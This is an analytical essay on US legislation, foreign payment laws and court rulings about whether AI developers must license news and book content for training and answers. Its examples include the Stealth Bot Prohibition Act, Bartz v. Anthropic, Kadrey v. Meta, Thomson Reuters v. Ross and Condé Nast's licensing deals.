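Publishers have put much of their recent effort into the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act. Coffey's association wrote the bill, according to AdExchanger's *A new bill targets bad bots that scrape websites without permission*. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced it in the House with two colleagues in July 2026. Lynch called it a "practical step" in a statement released by her office (2026), *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act to Increase Transparency*, and continued to accuse AI companies of using bots to "scrape and steal" journalism. Penalties could reach $53,000 per violation, according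 to Stan (2026), *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version in November with the support of 131 organisations, according to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* (2026).

The proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would do much less than Lynch asked for in 2024, and it would not settle whether a developer needs a licence. It would make opt-outs more useful, because a site can block a crawler only if the site can recognise it. Coffey had complained to Hawley that scrapers did not have to identify themselves accurately. But the bill could also hamper reporting. The lawyer Brown (2026) noted in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* that journalists use automated tools to investigate websites without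 alerting their subjects, and that researchers and archives also collect pages this way.

The White House opposes the kind of law Lynch wanted. In its March 2026 legislative framework, which Giella quotes, it said it believed training on copyrighted material was lawful and that Congress should leave the issue to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, which would reduce the cost of bargaining but not oblige any developer to pay. In September the Justice Department went further and backed OpenAI in its court case with the Times (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

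Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Making platforms pay for news

Lynch, Coffey and LeGeyt all saw earlier payment laws as a precedent. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have allowed publishers and broadcasters to bargain jointly, exempt from antitrust law, and let an arbitrator choose between the two sides' final offers if talks failed. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill in 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed in January 2025.

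Jarvis called the bill "legislated blackmail". He objected that it excluded outlets earning less than $100,000 a year. It also excluded newspapers with 1,500 or more full-time employees, so it would not have helped the New York Times.

Lynch put the payments under Australia's 2021 law at $140 million, which fits the common estimate of about A$200 million a year. The law lets the government designate a platform, which must then bargain with news companies and accept arbitration if talks fail. The government never designated one, and Google and Facebook signed private deals to avoid designation, after Facebook briefly removed news from its Australian service. Lynch and Coffey both told Klobuchar that journalism jobs increased afterward. The money probably helped, but employers were also recovering from the pandemic, and the deals were confidential.

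The American estimate Lynch cited, $11.9 billion to $13.9 billion a year from Facebook and Google Search, came from researchers at Columbia University, the University of Houston and the consultancy Brattle Group. They estimated how much of each platform's US revenue depended on news. For Facebook, they used the share of time people spent on news. For Google, they drew on a Swiss experiment that compared searching with and without news content. They assumed a fair bargain would split the extra revenue equally, which gave $1.9 billion for Facebook and $10 billion to $12 billion for Google.

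Actual payments have been much smaller than the American estimates, which Public Knowledge called exaggerated. Australia's $140 million a year would be about $1.8 billion if scaled to the US population. The equal split is one weak point in the estimates, because what each side can demand depends on what it would lose without a deal. Relying on time spent is another, because a Facebook user who sees no news may look at something else.

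Canada tested this when Meta responded to the country's 2023 payment law by removing news. Jarvis said Facebook lost no traffic while publishers lost up to a third of theirs. In her answers to Hawley, Coffey said Canadians did go to Facebook for news and had needed it during that year's wildfires. Both may be true, since people can miss the news on Facebook and still use the site. Google agreed to pay about US$75 million a year in exchange for an exemption from the law.

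Meta told Australian publishers in March 2024 that it would not renew its deals. The Australian government responded that December with a plan to charge large platforms whether or not they carried news, and to reduce the charge for those that paid publishers. The plan was still a proposal at the end of 2025. In Canada, Google received a five-year exemption in October 2024, and Meta's block was still in place at the end of 2025. Australia is dealing with AI and copyright separately, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports that a proposal there met growing opposition that month.

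These laws are an imperfect guide to AI licensing. Publishers lost visitors when Meta removed links in Canada, but if an AI developer stopped training on their articles, publishers would lose a possible customer and few readers. AI search is closer to the Canadian case, because it sends publishers some visitors and a company could respond to a payment law by leaving news sites out.

### Section 230 and AI answers

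Section 230 shields an online service from liability only for information that someone else provided, such as a user's post. Whether it covers a chatbot's answer depends on who provided the information in that answer.

Coffey wanted Congress to state that Section 230 did not cover AI-generated content, because these systems produce material themselves. Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed this in a 2023 bill. Public Knowledge thought that companies deploying language models generally had no protection under the existing text, but it supported a clarification because the question was complex. An answer that a model composes is hard to describe as someone else's information. The case for protection is stronger when a retrieval system quotes a false statement from a web page.

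Blumenthal said that no witness in his series of AI hearings had disagreed with him on this, and Jarvis replied that he did. Jarvis compared holding a model's developer liable for every use of the model to blaming the printing press for what people print. He thought responsibility usually lay with the user who requested something harmful or failed to check an answer, and sometimes with the company whose application misled the user. But when Blumenthal asked about a platform that used AI to create defamatory content, Jarvis agreed that the platform would be liable as the creator.

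Section 230 matters less to Lynch's main demand than the attention it received at the hearing might suggest. It already exempts intellectual property law, so OpenAI could not use it to defeat a federal copyright claim. It could matter if a chatbot attributed an invented libel to The New Yorker and the person libeled sued the chatbot's maker. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed repealing Section 230 altogether in her March 2026 draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy. Repeal would also remove news websites' protection from liability for readers' comments.

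## Whether training without a licence is fair use

Lynch told the senators the law was clear that copying is not fair use if it adversely affects the market for the copied work. But courts weigh market harm together with the three other fair use factors, and they ignore some kinds of harm altogether. A hostile review can quote a novel and ruin its sales, and the quotation may still be fair. In the "Pretty Woman" case of 1994, the Supreme Court explained that copying harms a market, in the legal sense, when people take the copy instead of the original, not when criticism reduces the original's sales.

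Lynch had some reason to stress market harm, which the Supreme Court called the most important fair use factor in 1985. In 1994, however, the Court said that all four factors should be weighed together.

Copyright protects wording, not facts, so a sale lost because a reader found a fact elsewhere does not usually count as market harm. When the federal appeals court in New York ruled that Google's book search was fair use, it gave the example of a student who needed only the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A search extract might supply the year and cost an author a sale, but the author's copyright does not cover that fact. Much of what a news site offers is facts of this kind.

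Lost licence fees are harder to judge. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee, so if every lost fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner. Courts therefore count only fees from markets that exist or are likely to develop. In 1994 the same New York court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists photocopied journal articles, partly because Texaco could have bought permission through the Copyright Clearance Center. Lynch named the Center in his statement to show that licensing was practical. It is a better example for him than music licensing because its existence helped publishers win a fair use case.

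### The developers' case

In its 2023 filing to the Copyright Office, OpenAI argued first that the copying served a new purpose. In a statement on 8 January 2024, it added that news was a tiny part of its training data and that no single source, including the New York Times, mattered much to what a model learned. It also accused the Times of manipulating prompts to make ChatGPT recite articles.

The point about scale helps OpenAI less than it appears to. If one newspaper contributes little, a fair price for its articles may be low, but that doesn't give OpenAI a right to copy them for free. Developers also need publishers as a group, even if they could do without any one of them.

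In written answers to senators, the law professor Lee (2025) argued that training should be judged separately from output. He said that an article a user later makes with a model would not undo the "highly transformative purpose" of building it. If a court accepts that separation, Lynch's evidence about lost readers is irrelevant to training, which is why Jarvis objected to Lynch treating training and output as one issue.

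### The first rulings on generative AI

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that training had been fair use, but they disagreed about market harm.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup held that training was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use, and that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

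The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, but they complained that it would help people write competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and said that copyright did not protect authors from such competition. He also held that the authors had no right to a market for training licences.

Facing a trial over the pirated copies, Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court gave its final approval in July 2026 and that the settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. The sum is a poor guide to the price of a training licence, because Anthropic paid it to end the piracy claims after winning on the training claims.

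In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman, sued over Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but he rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because a teacher's pupils cannot produce countless competing books in a fraction of the time it takes to write one. Chhabria thought that such books could dilute the market for the originals even if none copied them, and that this argument would often defeat fair use. The plaintiffs had barely raised it and had offered no useful evidence. He wrote that his decision did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, only that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments".

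Despite the result, Chhabria was close to Lynch's position, because he expected that developers would generally have to pay for the works they trained on. But his view depended on the evidence a plaintiff might bring in a particular case, whereas Lynch wanted a rule that spared publishers from having to bring any. Chhabria also agreed with Alsup that lost fees for training licences did not count as market harm when the use was transformative.

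The US Copyright Office had taken a position between the two sides a month earlier. In its report on generative AI training, released in pre-publication form on 9 May 2025, it concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. Non-commercial research was likely to qualify. The Office thought that copying vast numbers of works to make commercial products that competed with them went beyond the established limits of fair use, especially if a company obtained the works illegally. It accepted market dilution as a harm, along with lost licence fees where a licensing market existed or was likely to develop.

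The Office also agreed with Lynch that comparing a model to a human learner was a weak defence, since a student who wants to learn still cannot copy every book in the library. But the report does not bind any court, and President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after its release.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training came on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The case concerned a search engine for lawyers, not a chatbot or journalism. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that closed in 2021, had built the system. Users typed questions in plain English, and it returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy.

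Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, which it used to train its software to recognize a good result. Each memo contained a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that 2,243 of the questions matched Westlaw's wording so closely that no reasonable juror could doubt they were copied.

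Writing for the Third Circuit, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, upheld the ruling against Ross. The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had not used them fairly. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through the four factors:

1. Westlaw used headnotes to help people find law, and Ross used them to build something that did the same. The court called this "minimally transformative, at best", although Ross's customers never saw a headnote.
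2. The headnotes were published and largely factual, which slightly favoured Ross.
3. Ross had taken a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each as a complete work and found that Ross could have written its questions from the free court opinions instead.
4. Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw, so the copying harmed Thomson Reuters' market.

Ross could hardly deny competing with Westlaw, since it had advertised against Westlaw and some law firms had switched to it. At the oral argument in June, the judges spent much of their time asking whether Ross had built a market substitute, according to Ritti and Whitford (2026) in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*.

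The court also found that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI was "rapidly developing" (quoted in Mills), and Thomson Reuters already used them to train its own products. Bibas had reasoned similarly in 2025. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), he held that Ross had failed to show there was no potential market for such licences. The burden was on Ross because fair use is a defence.

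Mills takes the ruling to mean that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That reading is too broad, because the court also found that Ross's purpose was nearly the same as Westlaw's. The judges in Bartz and Kadrey refused to count lost training fees, but they considered the uses in those cases highly transformative.

Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She noted that Ross's system was not generative, because it returned passages judges had already written rather than creating new expression. Thomson Reuters had asked for a narrow decision. The company wrote in its brief, quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, that "This is not a generative AI case" and accepted that AI companies might sometimes copy fairly.

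Both sides nevertheless expect the ruling to matter. Madigan (2026) welcomed it on behalf of copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, calls it a disservice to the doctrine in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). The court's refusal to judge training apart from the product it served helps Lynch most, and the Times argues its case the same way. But people use ChatGPT to write code, translate letters and plan holidays, so a publisher would find it harder than Thomson Reuters did to show that the product has the same purpose as the work.

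The decision binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Judges in New York and California can choose whether to follow it.

| | Copies that replace the original | A flood of competing works | Lost fees for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | Authors alleged no infringing output | Rejected | Rejected |
| *Kadrey* | No evidence of it | Accepted in principle, but not proved | Rejected |
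| Copyright Office | Counts | Counts | Count where a market exists or is likely |
| *Ross* | Found, because Ross aimed to replace Westlaw | Not at issue | Counted |

The Times suit could produce a ruling that covers both news and generative AI. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let its main copyright claims proceed, and the courts combined the suit with similar cases against OpenAI. In January 2026 he upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Those records should be better evidence than either side had in 2024 of how often ChatGPT reproduces articles for ordinary users. The Justice Department has since supported OpenAI.

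### Were the goods stolen?

In *Dowling v. United States*, the 1985 case about bootleg Elvis Presley records, the Supreme Court distinguished copyright infringement from theft. Paul Dowling was still guilty of criminal copyright infringement, and he did not contest those convictions before the Court. Copying can therefore be a crime even if the copies are not "stolen" under the statute on stolen property.

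Judges use the word more loosely outside that statute. In *Bartz*, Alsup wrote that Anthropic could not escape liability for "the theft" by later buying a book it had taken from the internet. Senators did the same at a July 2025 hearing on pirated training data, where one complained that nobody had prosecuted the companies (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-202*). Pritt (2025), a lawyer who testified there, quoted a Meta employee who had written that the issue was "the piracy".

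This evidence makes Lynch's phrase look better than it did in January 2024, but it concerns pirated books. He did not say that anyone had taken Condé Nast's articles from a pirate library. Crawlers could collect many of them from the company's own websites, and Condé Nast deliberately let Google's search crawler through its paywalls. Alsup's ruling on pirated copies would not automatically cover pages that a publisher had put on the open web. Unlike Alsup, Chhabria considered Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as part of its training, though he left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them.

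A developer that bypasses a paywall is in a weaker position because US law separately prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers accused Anthropic of doing this in a suit filed in October 2026. For an ordinary web article, it is accurate to call the copying "unlicensed", but whether it is "infringing" depends on whether it was fair use.

### One article, three uses

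Suppose that The New Yorker publishes a long investigation, and an AI company copies it.

Lynch's argument is weakest if the company uses the article only for training. Two factors lean towards Condé Nast, because the company has copied every word and the magazine's prose is more creative than a wire report. But *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both support the company on the purpose of the use, and the copy in the training archive does not take readers from the magazine. Condé Nast would have to prove that the model's output was diluting the market for magazine journalism, or rely on a lost licence fee, which the two California judges refused to count but the Third Circuit counted in Ross's case.

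Lynch's argument is strongest when a chatbot repeats an article word for word. The reader then has less reason to visit the magazine, and the chatbot's copy serves much the same purpose as the original. Repeating a sentence or two might still be fair use as a quotation. OpenAI's reply that such copying is a rare bug is relevant to how much harm it does, but would not by itself excuse a long passage that did appear. Even if a publisher won its case over the repeated passage, the original training would not necessarily be unlawful.

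The remaining possibility is that the system fetches the article from the web when a user asks about it, and summarises it. Economic harm is easiest to believe in this case, and whether the company infringes depends on the summary. The company is free to report that an official took a bribe, because that is a fact, but it may infringe if its summary closely follows the article's structure and reuses its distinctive phrasing. The Copyright Office thought this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, was less likely than training to be transformative, since it often gives the user a summary or abridgement of the source. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon in New York let publishers, including Condé Nast, pursue a claim that the Canadian AI company Cohere had infringed with summaries that were not word-for-word copies. She found the claim plausible but did not decide whether Cohere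 had infringed.

### Do AI answers take readers away?

Lynch had no measurements of this in 2024. The Pew Research Center published some in July 2025, based on the browsing of 900 American adults that March. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of the Google results pages with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of the pages that had one.

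The comparison does not prove that the summaries reduce clicks, because Google does not add them at random. They appear more often for full questions, and someone who asks a simple question might not have clicked anyway. But very few people used the links in the summaries, which weakens the claim that sources regain readers through those links.

Publishers' own traffic has fallen too. The trade group Digital Content Next surveyed 19 of its members and found that visits from Google in May and June 2025 were typically 10% lower than a year before. In January 2026, the Reuters Institute at Oxford reported, using figures from the analytics company Chartbeat, that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites had fallen by a third in the year to November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. AI answers cannot account for all of the American fall, because that period began in the month of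 a presidential election, when Americans read an unusual amount of news. Google disputed such findings in August 2025, saying that its total clicks to websites were roughly stable, but it published no data that outsiders could check.

The figures make Lynch's forecast about search look sound, but they are weaker support for his legal argument about training. They measure answers that a search engine puts above its results, and a publisher would still have to distinguish readers it lost because its wording was copied from readers who only wanted a fact.

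### Condé Nast's own deals and lawsuits

In August 2024, seven months after the hearing, Condé Nast signed a multi-year agreement that lets OpenAI display material from The New Yorker, Vogue, Wired and other titles in ChatGPT and its search product. Lynch told employees that the money would begin to make up for revenue publishers had lost to technology companies. The companies did not disclose the price, and their announcement concerned displaying articles, so the agreement is weak evidence of what OpenAI would pay for training alone.

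In July 2025 news outlets reported that Amazon had agreed to license Condé Nast's material for Rufus, its AI shopping assistant. The material is attractive to Amazon because Vogue and GQ recommend things it sells. Condé Nast also worked with Microsoft and other publishers on a marketplace, announced in February 2026, where AI companies pay for content according to how much they use it.

In February 2025 Condé Nast joined the Atlantic, the Guardian, Forbes and other publishers in suing Cohere in New York. They accuse Cohere of copying their articles for training, reproducing and summarising them in its answers, and attributing invented articles to their publications. The last claim rests on trademark law. Lynch had made a similar complaint to Hawley, telling him that chatbots gave inaccurate rankings and recommendations under the names of Condé Nast's brands.

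The deals help Lynch's fair use argument because they are evidence of a market for licences. A court following the Texaco decision can ask whether a developer could have bought a licence, and Condé Nast can now point to companies that did. A contract that covers display is less useful in a dispute about training. But other publishers have sold training rights. The Times agreed in May 2025 to let Amazon train models on its articles for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year.

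The same contracts make it harder to argue that Congress had to act first. Lynch had told the senators that AI companies thought they were entitled to his content for free and would license it once the law clearly required them to. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft signed deals without that clarification. They may have paid partly because they feared losing in court. If so, the legal uncertainty that Lynch thought favoured developers also gave publishers some bargaining power.

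Lynch's case for legislation is stronger for publishers without famous magazines or the money for a long lawsuit. Even if training is fair use, a developer may pay for Vogue's name and a steady supply of its new articles. It has much less reason to pay a small local paper whose archive it has already copied.
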